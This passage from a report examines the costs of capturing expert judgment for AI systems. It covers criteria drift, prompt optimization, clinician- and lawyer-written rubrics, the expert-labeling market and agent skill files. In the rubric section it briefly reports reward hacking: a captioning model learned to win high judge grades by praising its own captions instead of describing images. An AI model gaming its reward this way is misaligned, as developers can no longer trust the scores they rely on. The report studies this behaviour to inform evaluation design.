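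The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided that it was enough if most were. The ban on hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike," one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked only for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

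The participants had at most 40 minutes, so more time might have led to firmer criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria were partly a response to what this particular model did. An example from insurance shows why nobody could write them all in advance:

1. An adjuster asks a model to summarize each suspicious claim, with one criterion: the summary must give the reasons for suspicion.
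2. The first summary lists eleven reasons, including the color of the envelope. The adjuster adds a limit of three.
3. The next summary gives three reasons but omits the most serious one. The adjuster adds that the strongest reason must come first.
4. A later summary puts the strongest reason first but accuses the customer of lying. The adjuster now bans accusations, and has to go back over summaries that earlier passed.

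The adjuster would never have listed eleven reasons in a report and so had no reason to forbid it. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge is relational, and the adjuster can easily state each criterion once an output shows the need for it. But a different model would make different mistakes and require different criteria. Some of the set-up work therefore has to wait until the system produces outputs, and changing the model adds to upkeep.

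Builders of expert systems also learned from watching prototypes fail, and ripple-down rules turned this into a method. However, adding an exception to ripple-down rules leaves earlier judgments unchanged, while a criterion that drifts can overturn them, as when a teacher revises a grading rubric halfway through a stack of essays.

AI can take over some of this work by suggesting criteria. Eight of the nine participants were pleased with EvalGen's suggestions, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. In a separate test on 100 product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria a person had confirmed, with a fully automatic system. EvalGen's four checks caught 73 percent of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49 percent. Both systems wrongly rejected 39 percent of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls,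 both caught only a third of the bad outputs, so a person's approval of the criteria did not make the checks reliable.

### Letting software improve the prompt

Once a person has chosen a measure of success, software can do much of the rewording of prompts. DSPy, a tool by Khattab and colleagues, tries different worked examples and phrasings of the instructions, and keeps the combination that scores best on a set of labeled cases.

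*GEPA* (2025) describes a method for learning more from each failure. Software runs a prompt on some cases and records the model's reasoning and actions. A language model reads these records, explains in ordinary language what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt, which the software tests. The software keeps several of the best prompts, including ones that do well on different cases, and combines what worked in each. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GEPA was 12 points more accurate than MIPROv2, until then the leading prompt optimizer. It often improved a prompt after a few trial runs, while reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) can require thousands.

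Optimizing prompts with software removes most of the trial and error at which the non-specialists failed, along with their habit of judging a prompt by one failure. The software still needs example cases and a way to score the results. A mathematics competition comes with an answer key, but an experienced adjuster has to supply the answers for suspicious letters. A poor measure can make the results worse. If the software used GPT-4o's preferences to choose prompts for mathematics problems, it might well select prompts that produce fluent wrong answers. When the criteria drift, someone also has to revise the measure and run the optimizer again.

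In the invented insurance example, the prompted model took 1,690 hours of work over three years, including 40 hours of set-up. If 10 of the set-up hours went into rewording the prompt and the rest into choosing and grading past cases, an optimizer that did all the rewording would save less than 1 percent of the total. If the optimizer also produced a better prompt that cut checking from 15 minutes a file to 14, that would save another 100 hours.

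## Expert-written rubrics and the market for expert judgment, 2024 to 2026

A rubric lists what a good answer needs and gives each criterion a weight. The adjuster who wanted the strongest reason first and no accusations had already named two criteria and only needed to weight them. An expert who grades answers one at a time must spend time on each, but once the expert has written a rubric, a model grader (an AI model that applies the rubric in place of a person) can score any number of answers. Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers paid doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write such criteria, and a sizable industry developed to recruit them.

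### How a rubric becomes a score

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish general principles that apply to every prompt, such as honesty, from rubrics for a single prompt. A developer can write a principle once and reuse it, but a grader can't use it to determine which facts a particular medical answer should include. Most of the expert labor therefore goes into rubrics for single prompts.

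Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EVORUBRIC*, give a short clinical example. A patient with diabetes asks how to store insulin, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that unopened insulin belongs in the refrigerator at 2–8°C, and that opened insulin generally keeps at room temperature for up to 28 days, depending on the type | +10 |
| Mentions keeping insulin away from direct sunlight and heat | +7 |
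| Wrongly says that insulin can be frozen or exposed to temperatures above 30°C | −10 |

The grader checks each criterion separately. The score is usually the points earned as a share of the points available:

**Score = 100 × (points for all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points)**

The positive points here add up to 17. An answer that gives the right temperatures and times but omits sunlight earns 10 of them, or 59 percent. If it also says that freezing insulin is fine, it loses those 10 points and scores zero.

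This rubric omits many details, such as that some long-acting insulin keeps for 56 days after opening and that patients should roll cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it. Guan's software added four criteria for details like these, worth 24 points in total. An answer with a perfect score on the original three criteria could score only 41 percent on all seven, so omitted criteria can matter more than the exact weights of the included ones.

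Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the experts rules for writing the criteria in *LEXRUBRIC*, a test of legal questions in Chinese. Each criterion must check only one thing, so citing the right law and applying it to the facts need separate criteria. The grader must be able to answer yes or no from the response alone. Before writing any rubrics, the experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as urgent deadlines and missing facts. This work is much the same as building what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook.

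The yes-or-no rule makes grading easier for a cheap model, but it fits some judgments poorly. For example, a claim summary can be slightly too suspicious, and an adjuster would have to define "slightly" in terms a grader can check.

### Using the score to train a model

A developer can use a rubric to test a finished model or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, which learned contractors' preferences from their rankings, a rubric states its criteria in ordinary language, so a developer can see why an answer scored badly.

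In one common method, the model answers the same question several times and the grader scores each answer. The software then calculates how far each answer is above or below the group's average:

**Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 40, 40, 60 and 100, the average is 60 and the advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. If all four score 100, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

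A rubric can therefore stop being useful for training because the model has improved. Someone then has to write harder criteria, which adds to upkeep, as criteria drift does.

Specific criteria are harder to cheat than an overall grade. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images. When a judge model compared each caption with a reference and gave it a single grade from 0 to 10, a small model learned to get high grades by praising its own captions instead of describing the picture. Its captions then beat the untrained model's in only 7.8 percent of comparisons, while the same model trained with rubrics won 68.6 percent. Shan and Shao warn, however, that a model can also learn to exploit the wording of rubrics.

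### Twenty clinicians and 823 cases

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how much clinician time the rubrics took. The study tested Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical program that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were synthetic.

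Two clinicians worked on each case independently, in four steps:

1. The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history.
2. The clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of the program and picked the best and the worst.
3. The clinician wrote weighted criteria, typically about five, starting from either a blank page or a draft.
4. A model grader scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

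The rubric would pass if the best note scored 80, 82 and 84 and the worst scored 60, 65 and 79, but it would fail if even one of the worst note's scores were 81. The test checks whether a machine applying the written criteria makes the same choice as the clinician.

The project produced 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed its test and nearly half failed. Among the 1,646 rubrics that the team used, the median gap between the scores of the best and worst notes was about 83 points out of 100. This gap is less impressive because the team had already removed rubrics that failed the test, and each rubric writer could see both notes while writing. It shows that a rubric can capture a clinician's preference between two known notes, but is weaker evidence that the rubric would catch a mistake found in neither.

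The clinicians reported 919 hours over five months, including the time they spent reading cases, ranking notes and reviewing scores. Shah and colleagues divide this by 3,108 accepted rubrics, slightly more than the 3,060 in their description of the dataset, and get 17.7 minutes per rubric. The cost looks quite different if only the rubrics in use count:

| 919 hours divided by | Minutes each | Cost at $100 an hour |
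|---|---|---|
| 3,108 accepted rubrics | 17.7 | about $29.50 |
| 1,646 rubrics used | about 33 | about $56 |
| 823 cases, with two rubrics each | about 67 | about $112 |

A company planning a similar project should probably budget $112 per case, unless it has a use for the spare rubrics.

The rubrics still saved a lot of clinicians' time. The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, and each wrote ten notes per case, for a total of 57,610 notes. The clinicians' work comes to just under a minute per note. Spending five minutes reading each note would have taken about 4,800 hours. In terms of the cost formula, the rubrics replaced checking effort with set-up effort that the team could reuse for each new version.

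### How well a two-cent rubric agreed with the clinicians

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric for each of the 823 cases, for about $14 in total, or roughly $0.02 each. The clinicians' rubrics cost about 1,500 times as much at $29.50 each, and 2,800 times as much at $56 each. The clinicians' hours also include ranking the notes and testing the rubrics, which nobody did for o3's rubrics.

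To compare the rubrics, the team used each one to rank the same ten notes and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. Identical rankings have a tau of 1. A tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on three pairs out of four, ignoring ties.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score of notes | Tau between two clinicians | Tau between clinician and model |
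|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did, mostly because agreement between the clinicians had fallen. Scores had bunched near the top, with at least a quarter of the notes getting 100 percent, and it is hard to rank notes that are nearly all good. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference."

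Agreement between clinicians and o3 also rose slightly. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and they do not describe rewriting these rubrics between versions. More likely, the notes had changed in a way that made the two kinds of rubric agree more often.

The study assessed whether notes recorded the consultation faithfully, not whether the medical decisions were sound. The team did not run the best-versus-worst test on o3's rubrics. Canvas Medical funded the work, and four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors, while the others include clinicians who evaluated the notes. Shah and colleagues note that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasizing different things. The clinicians found treatment plans, patients' emotions and who said what hardest to turn into criteria, and a tau of 0.45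 doesn't show whether o3 handled any of these.

### Rubrics for law and other professions

The lawyers' rubrics in Chen's project cost about twice as much per task as the clinicians' did. Three experts annotated each of 872 tasks, and each was paid $44.10 to $73.50 per task, for a total of about $154,000. The experts were legal practitioners or doctoral students who had passed China's national legal qualification exam, and their fee covered a reference answer as well as the rubric.

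Only 649 tasks made it into the finished test, so the cost was about $237 per task, or about $12.50 for each of the 12,337 criteria. Chen and colleagues checked the rubrics by scoring answers from three models of different sizes in the same family. If a smaller model clearly beat a larger one, or the scores barely differed, they examined the rubric for faults. An AI system proposed repairs, experts approved them, and the team dropped tasks that still did not separate the models well.

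This check saves expert time, but it uses a model's size as a stand-in for the quality of its answers. If a small model handled a subtle point of law better than a large one, a correct rubric would look faulty. The experts' review should catch some of these cases.

Sharing rubrics can spread their cost over many projects. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains criteria written by physicians for the kinds of health questions people ask ChatGPT. Other researchers can use these criteria without hiring their own physicians. Guan and colleagues, for example, trained models on 3,000 HealthBench questions and tested them on 500 others. Shared rubrics cannot cover everything, however. Hyperscribe's clinicians also had to consider each patient's history, including whether a note repeated something already in the chart.

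Experts can also start from a model's draft. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Xpertbench* for 1,346 tasks in finance, law, education, medicine and other fields. An expert supplied the task and a reference answer, and a model drafted a rubric from them. That expert or another then revised the draft and weighted each criterion from 1 to 10. At least one more expert reviewed the result, and senior experts rechecked about 30 percent of the tasks. Most rubrics had 15 to 40 criteria.

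Liu and colleagues do not report what this cost, so the saving from the drafts is unknown. The Penn Treebank's annotators worked faster and made fewer errors when they corrected a machine's draft, but the wrong tags they had to fix were visible on the page. Experts who revise a drafted rubric may correct its criteria without noticing that one is missing.

The grader also needed expert labor. Experts graded one model's answer to a task and explained their decisions, and the grader used this as an example when scoring other models on the same task. This took so much work that Liu and colleagues did it for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks. Even then, the grader's preferences agreed with the experts' only 52 percentage points more often than they contradicted them, which would mean 76 percent agreement if there were no ties.

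### Rubrics without experts

RubiCap generates rubrics without human writers. Five vision models each describe an image, and one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also the main rubric writer. It finds details that at least three of the five descriptions mention but the model in training missed or got wrong, and turns each into a criterion with a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, including $517 for descriptions from the two commercial models among the five.

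Huang and colleagues compare this cost of about $0.013 per image with $5 to $10 for commercial human annotation. However, the larger figure is the price of human-written captions, not human-written rubrics. They argue that people find it harder to write coherent criteria than captions. If so, the true gap would be even wider.

In EvoRubric, the model being trained learns to write criteria as well as answers. It produces eight answers to a question, looks for differences between them that the existing rubric misses, and proposes new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that appear wrong or redundant. For comparison, Guan and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write the new criteria, which cost about $186 per training run.

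| Rubrics | Writer | Cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Legal experts | about $154,000 | $237 |
| Shah and colleagues | Clinicians | $91,900 | $112 |
| Guan and colleagues, comparison run | GPT-4.1 | $186 | $0.06 |
| Shah and colleagues | o3 | $14 | $0.02 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using five models' captions | $628 | $0.013 |

At $112 per question, expert rubrics for the 3,000 medical questions in EvoRubric would have cost $336,000. Guan and colleagues tested what HealthBench's expert-written criteria were worth by training the same small model with different rubrics:

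| Rubrics used in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 34.2 |
| Fixed, written by a model | 38.9 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 41.8 |
| Written by experts, with new criteria from the model | 44.6 |
| Written by a model, with new criteria from the model | 45.1 |

Experts wrote better fixed rubrics than the model did. Updating the criteria during training helped more, and with updating it hardly mattered who had written the first version. The half-point difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much.

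This is good evidence that developers can do much of the training without experts. But a model grader produced the scores by applying HealthBench's physician-written criteria, so the evaluation still relied on experts.

In a human audit of the criteria for 20 medical questions, 39 percent of those left at the end of training were invalid when the frozen copy had not checked them, often because they contained factual mistakes. With the check, 5 percent were invalid, up from 1 percent after the first of four rounds of training. A criterion that rewards a false medical claim trains the model to make that claim, so even 5 percent could matter.

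### How to tell whether expert judgment is missing

Average agreement between rubrics is a poor test, because most outputs differ in ways that any competent reader would notice. Expert judgment matters most in unusual cases, which have little effect on an average. RubiCap's method could easily miss these cases. If only one of the five vision models identifies a rare bird correctly, the bird's name never gets into the rubric.

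Shah's data would allow a better test. Researchers could take the best and worst notes that one clinician picked, then score them with o3's rubric and with the other clinician's rubric. If the other clinician's rubric scored the best note above the worst much more often, o3's would be missing something that clinicians share. If both did equally well, the case for paying $56 would be weaker.

Another approach is to plant errors that only an experienced professional would notice. For example, a fluent, accurate summary of an insurance claim might omit that the customer had tripled the coverage a month earlier. An expert's rubric should mark this summary down heavily. If a model-written rubric does not, it has lost some of the adjuster's judgment.

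Experts could evaluate rubrics used in training by comparing the trained models' answers without knowing which rubrics had produced them. Guan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 50 medical questions, though both models had learned from machine-written criteria. Three annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers overall to those of the model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria, by 48 percent to 38 percent with the rest tied. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise but more often judged them less complete. A similar comparison that used expert-written rubrics and counted dangerous omissions separately would be more informative than another average score.

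### Who hires the experts

Most AI developers recruit experts through intermediaries. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring tool, now finds lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to evaluate and improve models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Chinese report based on coverage by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Among its competitors, Scale AI has long supplied training data to large technology companies, Surge AI specializes in expert preferences, and Handshake AI recruits through its academic network.

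Older online task platforms are changing too. Experts make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

The same article and InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) give some of the hourly rates that recruiters advertised in the second half of 2026:

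| Field | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Financial advice | $90 to $150 | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS |

The work in the financial listing includes auditing how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's appetite for risk and plans retirement withdrawals. At $400 an hour, a rubric that took 33 minutes would cost about $220 instead of $56.

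*The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally, found on December 4, 2026 that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the category covering law, medicine and finance, advertised rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. That category combines quite different jobs, so the figures are better treated as a starting point for research than as a measure of what a lawyer can earn.

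### Advertised pay and earned pay

An advertised rate applies only to the hours a platform pays for. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives a reported average of $110 an hour at Mercor in October, but warns that the listings don't show how regularly people can get work. It describes an experienced contractor who still had to search several platforms for open projects, and a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as that contractor did in a week.

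Suppose a lawyer works 10 paid hours in a week at $110 an hour, after spending 5 unpaid hours on applications and qualifying tests. The lawyer earns $1,100 for 15 hours, or about $73 an hour. The client's invoices list only the 10 paid hours, so an estimate of human effort based on them would be a third too low.

Mercor's revenue gives a rough idea of how much work there is. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and paid about two-thirds of it to contractors, according to the financial document that The Information obtained. At the reported average of $110 an hour, the contractors' share, about $410 million, would pay for 3.7 million hours of work, equivalent to about 3,700 full-time jobs over the six months.

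TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports Mercor's claim that its network has more than five million experts. If that is right, paid work averaged about 45 minutes per person over the six months. Most people in the network have presumably never done a paid task, while a much smaller group works regularly. Advertised rates are a poor guide to either group's income.

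About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, so the hours its experts worked fall outside the budgets of nearly all the organizations that later use those models.

### Data labor compared with computing

Some analysts think expert labor already costs more than the computing used to train the models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies, including about $870 million at Scale AI. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Their main estimate is based on what customers paid, whereas Kandpal and Raffel put a price on text that people had mostly written for free.

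However, the way they count costs favors their conclusion. According to their footnotes, they count only the computing for final training runs, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers. For data, they count companies' entire revenue, including any from work unrelated to the models compared.

They also report that data-labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. That growth rate can hardly apply to the whole market, since Mercor's annual revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million, which is small compared with Scale AI's $870 million.

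Zhu and Kang base their two case studies on the assumption that each human-made example costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, used about 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning, which would have cost $14 million at that price, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing. That price is reasonable for expert work and close to the $112 per case for Shah's clinicians. But Zhu and Kang don't establish that people made MiniMax's examples. At $0.06 each, the cost per question of GPT-4.1's rubrics, 140,000 examples would cost $8,400, less than 2 percent of the computing bill.

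Spending in 2026 also looks different from their estimate. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is nearly 15 times Mercor's revenue from all customers over the same period. Anthropic's figure covers all computing, not only training, so it does not refute Zhu and Kang's narrower claim about final training runs, but it makes human data unlikely to be the largest cost of running an AI company.

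Experts have not yet written tests for many kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 924 of 18,797 occupational tasks as covered by the AI benchmarks in its index. Mercor sells expert-written tests and benefits from making the gap look large, and many of the uncovered tasks are physical. Writing five cases for each uncovered task at $112 per case would cost about $10 million, which is small compared with Mercor's revenue, but rubrics for long or complicated jobs would cost far more than those for medical notes.

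Forecasts of the market's growth vary with what forecasters expect machines to take over. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* predicts that spending on data, including licenses for private collections as well as expert work, will pass $100 billion a year by 2030. That is 50 times the $2 billion annual rate Mercor had reached by June 2026. Mercor is preparing for a different kind of demand. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where a model can learn from whether it completes a task, with less need for a person to grade each attempt.

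## Instruction files and agent skills inside organizations, 2025 and 2026

AI developers hire lawyers and doctors who can teach a model how their professions generally work, but only an insurer's own staff know how it treats a loyal customer who has just switched policies. In 2025 and 2026 many organizations began putting this kind of knowledge into text files for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and editing documents.

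### What organizations write for agents

An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, tells a coding agent how a software project works, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. It typically contains an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file. The developer-written files in the study averaged 641 words.

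An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, examples and scripts for one kind of task. It is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a one-line description and the procedure. The agent uses the description to decide whether to open the rest. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public and partner collections, including some duplicates. The median length of the instructions is about 1,200 tokens, and 60 percent of the downloadable packages contain a single file. On a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, the average skill scored 6.2.

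Companies also give agents existing documents, such as playbooks and policies. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, argue that these omit much of what matters, which is found in chat threads, voice notes and the margins of PDFs.

Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, proposes a stricter format in which each skill covers one action. Each skill includes the procedure, its purpose, the tools to use, the approvals required, what to do next and scripts that check the result. A skill for referring a claim to the fraud team might specify when a manager must approve the referral and include a script that rejects any referral without a policy number. The format is meant to spare senior engineers from repeatedly correcting agents and new colleagues. Bakal calls this burden the "institutional knowledge tax," which falls mostly under checking effort in the cost formula.

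The paper mainly presents a design, but it also reports on 87 skills in use at Yahoo, Bakal's employer. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week each, or about 174 hours a week in total. If each skill had taken 20 hours to write, it would take ten weeks of those savings to make up for the writing time. Nobody timed the work to check the engineers' estimates.

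### What company rules leave out

Li and Zhao describe four gaps in written rules. In their refund example, a customer-service policy omits a simple exception. The insurance examples here are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the rule stops working | "Refer claims on new policies" omits customers who moved from an older policy |
| Runtime value | A fact about the present case | The agent knows that earlier policies matter but not whether this customer had one |
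| Responsibility | Who must find out or decide | "Send complex cases to a person" does not define "complex" or tell the person what to decide |
| Learning | What to change after a mistake | The company adds another prohibition and leaves the faulty rule as it was |

The O-I-B-A-R method is named after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. The expert states a judgment, a condition under which it holds and a real case in which it failed. The failure has to add information, as the loyal customer's case does by showing that policy history matters. "The rule does not apply to old policies" would only reverse the rule. The analyst then turns the failure into a question for future cases: "Did the customer hold an earlier policy with us?" If a database has the answer, the agent looks it up. If not, a human colleague gets that specific question to decide.

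The result of each case can confirm the rule, show that a threshold should change, or reveal a missing factor. If the agent keeps flagging honest claims on policies 25 days old, the 30-day limit may be too high. But if the mistakes all involve customers who switched policies, changing the limit will not help much.

Li and Zhao also offer a way to judge how much might still be missing. Suppose that T cases in a row reveal no new factor, and that the cases are independent and drawn from a stable mix. Then, with 95 percent confidence:

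**Chance that the next case reveals a new factor ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/T)**

After 60 such cases the limit is about 5 percent. An insurer with 2,000 files a year could still receive nearly 100 that depend on something nobody has written down. The calculation also fails if staff stop reporting mistakes, because the lack of reports would make it look as if nothing were missing.

Nobody has yet shown that agents do better with rules written this way. Li and Zhao present the method as a proposal, acknowledge that interviewers used similar contrasts to build expert systems, and suggest comparing the time it takes with that of older techniques.

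### Getting time from colleagues

Any such method needs an expert who is willing to talk. For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers for four years at a multinational fashion company they call Weave. The developers built tools for other departments and needed to learn from people such as supply chain allocators, store managers and finance managers, but could not require them to meet.

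Narayanan and colleagues compare two projects by the same developers, one that succeeded in drawing out the expertise and one that failed. Since the team was the same, a difference in interviewing skill is an unlikely explanation. They identify three conditions that helped:

- It was clear whose job the task was.
- The task was central to that person's work.
- The people who did the task did it in much the same way.

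These conditions made it easier to see whom to ask and left the necessary knowledge with fewer people. A dedicated fraud team at an insurer would probably meet all three. Twelve branch managers who each handled a few suspicious claims a year in their own way would meet none of them.

The difference can add many hours that a project never records. Suppose the fraud team's knowledge takes 20 hours of interviews with two people. The branch managers' knowledge might take 36 hours of interviews, 12 hours of finding and persuading the managers, and 20 hours of reconciling their answers. A time sheet for interviews would show 36 of those 68 hours. Failed projects add more hours, and if half of all attempts fail after similar effort, each working system takes twice the hours its own records suggest. Two projects are too few to show how common failure is, but they do show that a skilled team can fail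 for reasons an interview technique would not fix.

### Making one skill

Suppose the adjuster cooperates and the insurer asks an analyst to write a skill for preparing fraud referrals. The analyst starts by watching the adjuster work through five to ten old files, as a knowledge engineer would have done. The analyst might notice that the adjuster opens the policy history before reading the letter, a habit that isn't in the company manual.

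The next step, writing the procedure, takes much less work than it used to. A knowledge engineer had to define a vocabulary and translate every step into formal rules, whereas the analyst can write "check whether the customer recently raised the coverage" without defining coverage for the model. The adjuster still has to supply the exceptions by recalling past failures one by one.

The analyst then packages the skill. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks on which skills helped most and found that good skills included working scripts, the name of the right data source and its quirks, and the exact output format. The analyst might therefore add a script that counts the days between the policy's start and the fire. The analyst also needs to write the one-line description carefully, because an agent may not open a skill if its description is vague. Knowledge engineers had no equivalent task,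 because the inference program searched the rules itself.

Testing a skill resembles the overnight runs of old cases at Stanford. The agent works through files that the analyst did not use when writing the skill, both with and without it, and the adjuster supplies the correct answers. Each file needs several runs because a model's output varies.

In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) automated much of this loop for Pegasus, a system that manages scientific computing workflows. They had written its skills with a leading commercial model, but many scientists would use them with free models. Their software tested 21 such models on 17 tasks and sent recurring failures back to the commercial model that maintained the skills, which led to five changes. Some apparent model failures were faults in the test setup,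 and one significant effect disappeared once the team properly enforced its restrictions on the agents. Someone therefore has to check whether the skill caused a failure before rewriting it.

### Whether expert-written skills pay

Li and colleagues ran a large controlled test of whether skills help agents complete tasks. The 87 tasks came from eight fields, and most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Eighteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for quality. Each attempt was graded pass or fail by automatic tests. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

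*SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, reports nearly the same gain on an earlier version of the benchmark, 16.2 points from a lower starting rate of 24.3 percent. Skills evidently still helped the better models of mid-2026, although the benchmark's tasks had also changed.

The average gain is probably higher than most companies would see. The organizers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they used skills from the top quarter for quality. Much of the knowledge in the skills was also public. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. Only 1.9 percent of attempts passed without a skill, compared with 68.5 percent with a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method. The skill saves a lot of work for anyone who needs the answer, but a hydrologist could have stated the method in a sentence.

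Short and medium-length skills raised the pass rate by about 20 percentage points, while the longest, used in only five tasks, raised it by 0.7. Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do.

A skill can still quickly save more time than it takes to write. If writing it takes 20 hours and a person needs two hours to redo each failed task, a 16.6-point gain in the success rate saves about 33 hours per 100 tasks. The savings match the writing time after about 60 tasks, provided somebody notices the failures. Computing costs hardly affect this. With Claude Code and Opus 4.7, skills raised the average cost of an attempt from $5.21 to $6.74, and with some other models they lowered it.

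Downloading other people's skills to avoid the 20 hours has produced poor results. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public web development skills on 1,000 tasks with four models. On average, the skills reduced success by 1.3 to 4.2 percent and raised token costs by 72 to 394 percent. Among the skills that helped, rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples, which gives some support to Li and Zhao's emphasis on recording failures. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even good skills lost much of their value when agents had to pick them out from among irrelevant ones. A company with hundreds of skills therefore also has to spend time removing and organizing them.

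### Skills that models write for themselves

If a model could write the skill, the organization would need neither the analyst nor the adjuster. Li and colleagues tested whether a model could, using three of the 18 combinations. One session of the agent read the task and wrote a skill, and a new session then used it.

| Agent and model | No skill | Model-written skill | Human-curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
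| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice explains only part of this deficit. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI attempts that the team examined, the agent never opened the skill. In some other attempts, Claude Code used up its effort writing the skill and never finished the task. Agents that did use their own skills sometimes repeated mistakes they had confidently written there. One skill listed a 3D scan's units as millimeters, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. That example is doubtful, though, because the organizers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well.

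Other experiments avoid some of these problems and still favor people over models. *FinSkillBench* (2026) gave nine models investment-management tasks. Skills the models wrote themselves raised the average score only from 0.366 to 0.371, while curated skills raised it by a large amount. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, repeatedly rewrote existing skills without feedback on whether the changes helped. After 30 rounds, the skills scored an average of 6.0 points below the originals. Most of the knowledge lost in one model's rewriting was knowledge the other model did not write on its own either, so giving the file to a different model would not restore it.

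Systematic optimization can reverse the result. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the tasks from Li and colleagues' benchmark, it reached 60.7 percent, compared with 56.4 percent for human-curated skills and 45.5 percent with no skill. This is strong evidence that people need not write the text of a skill for tasks with clear right answers. To test whether an optimized skill beat the one its adjuster wrote, an insurer would still need old claims with reliable verdicts.

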